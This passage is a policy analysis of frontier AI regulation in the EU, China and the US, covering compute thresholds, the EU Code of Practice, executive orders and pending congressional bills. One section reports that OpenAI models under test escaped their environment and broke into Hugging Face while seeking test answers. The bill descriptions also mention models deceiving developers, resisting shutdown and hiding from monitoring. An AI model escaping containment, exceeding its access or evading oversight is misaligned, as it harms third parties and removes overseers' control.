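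The details of the deal fit a compromise better than a victory for Parliament. Parliament won binding duties enforced by fines. France, Germany and Italy did not get self-regulation, but companies could use a code of practice to show that they complied, and the evaluation duty did not apply to most models. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out* had described the deal as close to a Commission proposal halfway between Spain's text and the wishes of those three governments. A day later, after the final session, Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

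### Where the threshold came from

Researchers in AI governance had suggested measuring a model's training computation, and EU negotiators took up the idea late. A prominent paper of July 2023 gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of "one simple approach" to defining dangerous models. President Biden used the same number in an executive order that October. CSIS found that his order became a benchmark for the EU negotiators, who considered figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶.

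Spain proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ on November 28. By December 7, a leaked compromise set it at 10²⁵, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The published drafts show when the number changed but not who asked for the change, and the Commission's proposal was not public at the time. The drafts also don't prove that anyone traded a lower threshold for lighter duties on ordinary models. But once the duty to evaluate applied only to models above the threshold, Parliament had more reason to want it low enough to cover some models.

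The threshold of 10²⁵ operations was meant to capture the most advanced models, which cost tens of millions of euros to train, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The evidence for it was therefore mostly a list of existing models and their estimated computation. No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at that level. Hacker (2023), a law professor who responded the day after the deal, thought the threshold was too high because it covered only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini, and one or two others. KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI industry's association, objected to any computation threshold and complained that the last round of talks had tightened this one.

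The threshold, a quick compromise from 2023, has proved hard to revise even though the Commission can change it without new legislation. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update because tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the number would free some developers from the strictest duties. Leaving it unchanged would spread the regulator's staff over more models, including some well behind the frontier.

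### The Code of Practice

The act's duties for the most advanced models are short and general. For instance, a developer must evaluate its model with "state of the art" methods, but the act does not say which dangers to test for or who should do the testing. Legislators left such questions to a Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote California's report on frontier AI. About a thousand participants commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on July 10, 2025, after the act's deadline of May 2.

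External evaluation is the clearest case of a safeguard that legislators dropped and experts restored. The Code's first draft asked for independent expert assessment in general terms. The third required developers to obtain an outside assessment of a model's systemic risks, including tests of the model, before releasing it. Companies replied that the act let them evaluate their models internally, so the Code could not demand more. According to CSIS, Bengio answered that companies should not "grade their own homework." The final Code keeps the requirement but narrows it to tests of the model. Developers can skip outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators.

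The effect of the exceptions depends on how the AI Office interprets them. Suppose a company releases a new version of its model every two months and declares each one similar to the last. After a year, the sixth version may be far more capable than the only one that outsiders tested. A strict regulator would reject the claim of similarity at the second or third version, but the exception sets no limit on how much a model can change and still count as similar.

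The list of risks shrank during drafting. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four of them. Automated research became one of the capabilities that developers consider when they look for other risks, and discrimination falls under a broader instruction to consider fundamental rights. The experts involved did not all want the same safeguards. Civil society groups had fought to keep discrimination on the compulsory list, while the researchers most worried about catastrophes had less reason to.

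Incident reporting, by contrast, became more exact. The first draft stayed close to the act's own phrase, "without undue delay." The final Code sets deadlines that depend on the kind of incident, according to CSIS:

- Two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure
- Five days if it is a major breach of cybersecurity, which includes the theft of a model
- Ten days if someone dies
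- Fifteen days if it seriously harms health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A company that follows the Code must report the theft of a model even if nobody has been hurt, which California's S.B. 53 does not require.

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, a developer that doesn't sign can show by other "adequate means" that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

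### What the Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would delay and trim the AI Act's high-risk rules. Most of these rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to follow them. The proposal then moved quickly. Parliament confirmed its position on March 25, 2026, and its first three-way negotiation with the Council and the Commission took place the next day (Council of the EU, 2026).

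A later round of talks failed, partly over rules for AI in industrial products. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted deep cuts, while his Social Democratic coalition partners urged their colleagues in Parliament to resist. Negotiators reached a deal early on May 7, and Parliament approved it on June 16. The law entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline it was meant to move.

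High-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until August 2, 2028, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Merz got part of what he wanted. According to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), makers of machinery that contains AI need to follow only machinery safety rules, with extra safeguards that the Commission will propose.

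Parliament and the Council also refused some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission had proposed to let companies stop registering a system in a public database if they judged it not to be high-risk, despite its use in a listed area. Nobody outside the company could then have questioned that judgment. Osborne Clarke found that the final law keeps the duty to register and restores a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias.

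The Omnibus left the duties on the most advanced models in place. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over those models. The rules that negotiators added to the act in a few weeks therefore took effect on schedule, while the high-risk rules, which the EU had been working on since 2021, were delayed.

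### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations during the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

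A fine would come late in any investigation. The AI Office would probably start with informal talks or a request for documents. It doesn't have to announce either, so the public may not learn of the first cases until long after they begin. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic*, Parliament proposed a legal duty to give the office enough resources during the Omnibus talks. The office also faces political pressure from abroad, because the largest developers are American and the Trump administration, Kraus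 reports, has lobbied against efforts to carry out the act.

### China's three months

On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI and gave the public until May 10 to comment. The regulator and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on July 13, without needing a legislative vote. The measures took effect on August 15.

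Chinese legal scholars and technology companies objected that some of the draft's duties were impossible to fulfill. A language model produces text by predicting likely words, so no developer can guarantee that every answer is true. The final measures required developers to work toward these results rather than guarantee them.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
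| Who must comply | Anyone who develops or uses generative AI to serve the public in China | Providers of services to the public, with research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
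| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' real names | Provider must verify them | Requirement removed |
| Security assessment before launch | All services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Specific fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | Removed, with penalties left to existing laws |

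The agencies don't publish the comments they receive, so it is hard to separate the scholars' influence from the companies'. Both groups also had help from within the government. China's economy was weak in 2023, and ministries responsible for industry and science wanted Chinese companies to catch up with OpenAI. Those ministries joined the Cyberspace Administration in signing the final text.

China kept the duties that protect the state's control over information. Output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the government. Providers must also label generated images and video, protect personal data, handle complaints, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The security assessment still covers most popular chatbots, since almost any of them could influence public opinion. Baidu and several other companies opened their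 chatbots to the public on August 31, 2023, after getting approval. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services.

China's 2023 measures require pre-release review, as American and European proposals use the term. Neither the EU nor any American state requires this for frontier models. But the Chinese review mostly tests for political and other forbidden content. A technical standard of February 2024 asks providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to test the service on a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers in the sample must be acceptable, and the service must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer. A model could pass these tests and still help a skilled attacker break into a power grid. The 2023 measures did little about catastrophic risks, though China has since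 started planning for AI emergencies.

### Did delegation protect the safeguards?

The EU and China both left important details to specialists after the main text was final. In Europe, this helped bring back external evaluation, which was in Parliament's June 2023 text, disappeared from the December deal, and returned in the Code 19 months later. Legislators exhausted by a 37-hour session were poorly placed to decide when an outside test is necessary, while Bengio's group could spend months on the question and publish drafts for others to criticize.

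Lobbying shifted to the drafting of the Code, where the decisions were now being made. As the future signatories, developers had their own workshops with the people who led the drafting, while hundreds of other participants mostly commented in writing or in large online meetings. Technical drafting also gets less press coverage than a political dispute such as a walkout in Brussels. Companies could threaten not to sign, which civil society groups could not do, and the Code would be useful only if enough developers accepted it. This probably helps explain the exceptions to external evaluation and the shorter list of compulsory risks.

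Still, the companies' influence had limits, because the act's duties applied to them whether or not they signed the code. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code without initial sanctions, which a developer that disliked external evaluation could have left. The act instead requires that developer to persuade the AI Office that some other method is adequate, and since August 2026 the developer risks a fine if it fails.

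Delegation worked less well for the high-risk rules, whose details went to the European standards bodies. These bodies work by consensus and usually take years. Soon after the December deal, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* warned that formal standards might not keep pace with AI. The standards were late, and the delay became the main argument for postponing the law itself. The drafters of the Code finished ten weeks late but before the duties applied, so opponents of those duties could not use the same argument.

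Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues more broadly against the safety advocates' strategy in Europe. To rescue the rules on general-purpose models at the last minute, they had to help save the whole act, including parts that industry and many conservatives disliked. He thinks this tied them to an unpopular law and used up goodwill they would need later, and that they should have focused on building expert public institutions. The Omnibus is some evidence against him, since the backlash he described fell mainly on the high-risk rules and spared those the safety advocates had wanted. The EU also did part of what he recommends, because the AI Office is a public institution with technical staff, and the act gives it powers that a purely advisory institute would lack.

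## What has political pressure produced in Washington?

American officials who test frontier models have never had a statute to rely on when they want access to a model, as the EU's AI Office does. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The requirement had lasted less than 15 months. A testing institute that the Commerce Department set up under Biden survived, though WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that it has changed its name twice. It still examines models, but only those that companies choose to submit.

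### The canceled order and the signed one

Anthropic feared that hackers could use its Mythos model to attack critical infrastructure, so it initially shared the model only with the government and a small group of technology companies and financial institutions. The White House then reportedly stopped Anthropic from adding more companies (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Officials paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and the British government had found it almost as capable. The government was in effect licensing one company's model without a rule about which models needed permission.

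A voluntary review would have replaced this improvisation with a standard procedure. Kahn reports that officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating the text. The Commerce Department wanted to keep control of model testing and the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the FDA's drug approval process. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

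David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March, attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. But on the morning of Thursday, May 21, he called Trump to oppose it because he feared that the review would work like a license and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke with the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*.

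The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, while Musk and Zuckerberg ran competing companies. Semafor reports that the opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. But the calls may have mattered less than they seem to, since one of Axios' sources said the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation." Yet 79 percent of Republican voters favored government testing of models before release in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned about existential risk from AI.

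Twelve days later Trump signed an order with the same title.

| Provision | Draft canceled on May 21 | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Voluntary, for up to 90 days | Voluntary, for 30 days |
| Compulsory licensing | Section 3(c) denies that the review authorizes it | Same sentence |
| Test for which models qualify | Classified benchmarks, led by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified benchmarks, which the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies must develop within 60 days |

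Press accounts of the change seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 would leave the text almost the same. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes a narrowed order with a shorter review period. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, which was probably the version Trump had refused to sign the day before. When Frazier and Rozenshtein analyzed the canceled order on May 26, they used a leaked draft with the same title and licensing sentence as the signed order, but they were still discussing a 90-day window.

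The comparison also makes Sacks's later victory look smaller. A source told Axios that he had secured the shorter window, kept the review voluntary, limited it to advanced models and pushed for the language against licensing. The May draft already made the review voluntary, applied it to "covered frontier models" and included that language. The only clear change between the two texts is the length of the review, though Sacks may have won the other points in earlier negotiations.

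A shorter review would leave officials with fewer models to examine at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months, and doubt that the testing institute has the resources to handle such a load. If each of those models spent 90 days in review, officials would have about six to examine at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day window. But software companies would have a third of the time to repair the flaws that a model had found.

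The classified benchmarks are harder to judge. Outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible, and officials could use it to favor some companies. But the NYU Stern Center points out that any compulsory review would also need a government test of when a model has become dangerous. If agencies build a good test, a later Congress could use it.

The order's sentence on licensing didn't stop the government from compelling companies, because it limited only what officials could do under that section. Later in June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill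 switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, officials would respond to the next scare with whatever they could put together quickly.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with their normal restrictions reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. They accessed some internal data and several credentials, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models or datasets. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on July 21. The models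 included GPT-5.6 Sol, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports, and one that OpenAI had not yet released.

The breach was a fairly mild focusing event. It gave Congress a warning, but the known damage was modest and nobody died, so there were no grieving families like those who had appeared in earlier campaigns for drug and car safety.

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI. Both were in progress before the disclosure, and neither was a response to the breach. The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, Virtualization & Cloud Review notes, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2. As Kingdon's framework would lead us to expect, the sponsors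 then cited the breach as a reason to pass the bills they already had. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors," according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### What the bills take from technical research

Members of Congress announced several more proposals over the next two months.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Ideas from technical research | Latest known status |
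|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Compute thresholds, outside evaluation, and the danger that a model deceives or escapes its developer | In committee, with one sponsor rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow or shut down a system, and a government power to order it | Shutdown in stages, and the danger that a system resists it or hides from monitoring | In committee in late November |
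| Sanders-Casar ban | Permanent ban on superintelligence | The danger that people could not control a system more capable than themselves | Announced in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidance on finding and controlling AI agents | Identifying agents and monitoring their actions | Announced in September |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune talks | Companies responsible for reducing harm from their models, according to reports of drafts | Hard to judge without an agreed text | Stalled in late September |

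The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of these. Its sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds a test of how much a company spends on AI development. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

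- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also let a licensed outside organization assess its risks continuously.

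The FRONTIER Act's spending test would fix a weakness in the state laws. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue that has spent $3 billion building models would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold and avoid the state's main duties, but the act would require it to have a safety framework and an audit. The act would also require a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. California's law has no such provision.

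The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," even if the developer used it only internally. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had no comparable protection in June, as far as published accounts show.

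The sponsors consulted during the seven weeks between releasing the draft and introducing the bill. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. AVERI, an organization that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's strong audit provisions and narrower preemption in a statement preserved by Capitol Releases. Cosponsors and auditors both have reasons to praise the bill, but the text did change in ways experts had asked for. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

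The proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar starts from a more pessimistic reading of the research. It would permanently ban systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities," or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the government, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Both tests would be difficult to apply. The first does not specify which humans or tasks, so it might cover a system that equals an average office worker or only one that equals the best scientists. Nobody can safely test directly whether a system could dominate humans, so researchers would have to develop and agree on an indirect measure before the ban could work.

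### Why the Kill Switch Act would probably miss the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, presented the AI Kill Switch Act as a way to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) discusses whether the bill would have covered that incident, which depends on three definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

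Under the first definition, a system must have used more than $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI's most advanced models very likely meet this test.

The second concerns the company, which must make "such technology" available to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI easily qualifies if officials count its models together. If they count each model separately, the unreleased model fails because it had no customers. Even GPT-5.6 Sol would fail, because OpenAI released it in 2026 and it could not have earned anything in 2025. On that reading, every new model would be exempt for its first calendar year.

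The third definition is the most serious obstacle. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and the breach began during a test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill limits the term to testing in a controlled environment. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion ended when the models escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing," and OpenAI could reply that its test was still running.

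If the breach was not a covered incident, OpenAI would not have had to report it within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown. OpenAI would still have had to keep a working off switch if the bill covered the company. The switch would have been little help at first, because OpenAI did not know about the attack for roughly a week, according to a letter from House members quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

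The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers test models by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and a duty to report every success would punish the companies that test most thoroughly. The drafters could keep that protection and still cover the breach by ending the exclusion once a system affects computers outside the test. They had ten days between the date on the draft and the bill's introduction, but only two of those came after OpenAI explained what had happened. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering the breach, since its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident without exempting tests, and applies the testing exemption only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

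### The September talks and the White House accord

Pressure on Congress grew in September. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before, but that the process still looked slow.

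A bill seemed most likely to come from the Senate. Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced an AI bill in 2023 and were revising it with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the revised bill the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go.

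ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups tried to influence the text with a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. Their minimum demands were binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. They left whistleblower protection off this list, although they said it deserved attention. The short list made their demands easier to remember in a fast negotiation, but it also showed negotiators which safeguards they could drop.

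House members had even less time. Ten of them, including the main sponsors of both July bills, wrote to their leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 107 Democrats sent another letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess. Johnson had said on September 13 that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the next day Trump called the fear that AI would destroy the world a "hoax." Johnson then canceled the last day of votes, so the recess began early and ran through the election.

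Everett and Gold (2026) reported on September 29 that the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated. Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord the same day.

The accord promised outside audits, which researchers had sought for years, but it lacks the auditor licensing and penalties that would give audits force under the FRONTIER Act. Under the act, the government would license the organizations that assess the very largest developers, and a company that refused an audit could pay up to $1 million a day. The accord may have eased the pressure for a law by letting opponents say that companies had already agreed to audits, but it can't have caused the Senate talks to fail, because they had stalled before anyone signed it.

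Anthropic took its own draft bill to members of Congress in October. The draft included compulsory testing and independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would be able to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, but no agency could suspend one itself. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that clause after its experience in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

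### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Technology companies want one national set of rules, and many will accept some federal duties in return. Preemption could therefore win votes for a safety bill, but it also loses votes among people who think the states have done better than Congress.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws without any safeguards have gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Three federal actions followed, none of them a statute. Trump's order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July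 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, an assumption that no independent body has confirmed.

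Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The summary of the July bill gives no expiry date, so its preemption may be permanent.

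On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version. It would change preemption so that federal rules set a minimum that states could exceed, and it would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico, as cited in Lau and colleagues. By December 1 Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

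A federal floor is simple to apply only when the state and federal laws differ in one respect. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive and California's 15-day deadline would be preempted. But if another state required reports within three days only for incidents that injure someone, and the federal law also covered the theft of a model, the state law would have a stricter deadline but narrower coverage. A court might then have to decide which law protected people better. Companies would also still have to follow different rules in different states, which they want preemption to end.

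Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative whose bill the White House opposed, wants Congress to deal with catastrophic risks and leave matters such as deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He also objects to temporary preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The midterms and the year-end session

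The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Lau and colleagues report that by December 1 the Democrats had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice.

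This was a strong result for AI as a political issue, but it showed little about what voters wanted Congress to do about frontier models. The question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity prices and local disruption. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. A politician could respond to all of this by making data centers pay for their power, without requiring any safety tests.

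The old Congress had a few weeks left to pass bills before January, when the new one meets. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. Lieu told reporters on November 9 that Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act in the same period, but on November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. On December 2 Keith said the states were acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

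Congress was busy with other technology issues. Another focusing event, a scandal over the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, had produced support in both parties for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Several bills were ready and could be attached to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favored adding chip restrictions to it.

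Congress also passed a nearly 500-page bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Senators introduced it in September, the same month the AI safety talks stalled. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19 and the House 249 to 176 on December 1, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026).

### Why there was still no frontier safety law

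Lack of time is part of the explanation. The House was away for the seven weeks after alarm about AI peaked, and Obernolte and Trahan's original draft would have had to go through as many as eight committees. They split it into smaller bills, and 11 of these cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none reached the floor. The permitting law shows that these obstacles could be overcome. It changed several major environmental laws and opponents in the Senate delayed it, but it still passed in under three months.

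President Trump wanted to sign the permitting bill, but he opposed a safety law. He had canceled even a voluntary review in May because he thought it might slow American companies down, and he was still dismissing the risk in September. Republican leaders who scheduled a vote on a safety bill would have been asking their members to defy him shortly before an election. His opposition was probably the main reason no safety law passed in 2026.

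The Senate's own negotiators also could not agree on a text. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz controlled the committee, so a bill they both supported would have had a good chance of a vote. Their dispute with Klobuchar was about how strict the law should be. By then researchers had supplied plenty of ideas, but they had not settled how much government power each party should accept.

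After the election, Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they could expect better terms in January, when they would control both chambers. Trahan's rewrite moved toward what her party wanted but risked losing her Republican partner. Some Democrats reasoned the same way about the permitting bill. Casar urged his colleagues to use their coming majority to demand more, but 46 of them voted for the bill.

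Waiting has its own risks. Senate Democrats were already divided over whether to create a special AI committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own authority. Even with their larger majority of 56 seats, Senate Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

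## Do the safeguards that survive still do their technical job?

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, and New York's act was not yet in force, so American developers still answered mainly to California. State rules and their European counterparts can remain law without reducing the risks that researchers had in mind. Sometimes the drafters left a gap that legislators could close with an amendment. In other cases the technology has changed since they wrote the rule.

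### Compute thresholds

Legislators use training computation as a proxy for a model's capability because models generally become more capable when developers use more computation to train them. The proxy is convenient because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, engineers have fairly well-established ways to measure computation, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and data center operators may be able to check the figure. By contrast, nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been built.

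The proxy weakens as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, performance that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

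President Biden's order used 10²⁶ in October 2023, so the last column is a rough guide to late 2026. By then, even at the slower rate, a developer could match the models that the order was meant to cover while staying below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Both rates are only illustrations, but at either one the equivalent model falls below the EU's threshold before late 2026, after about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 at the faster one.

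Developers can also improve a model's abilities without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one; fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training; and inference, the computation a model uses to answer. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below the American threshold, and then lets it work on each problem for hours, try a hundred solutions and keep the best. The model may now find software flaws that it would have missed in one attempt, but its training total is the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

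*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the computation spent on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Two other uses of computation have become more important: reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practices tasks and gets feedback, and inference, which is running the model. Legislators can account for reinforcement learning by counting the computation from every stage of training. Inference is harder to count because it varies with each use and continues for as long as people use the model.

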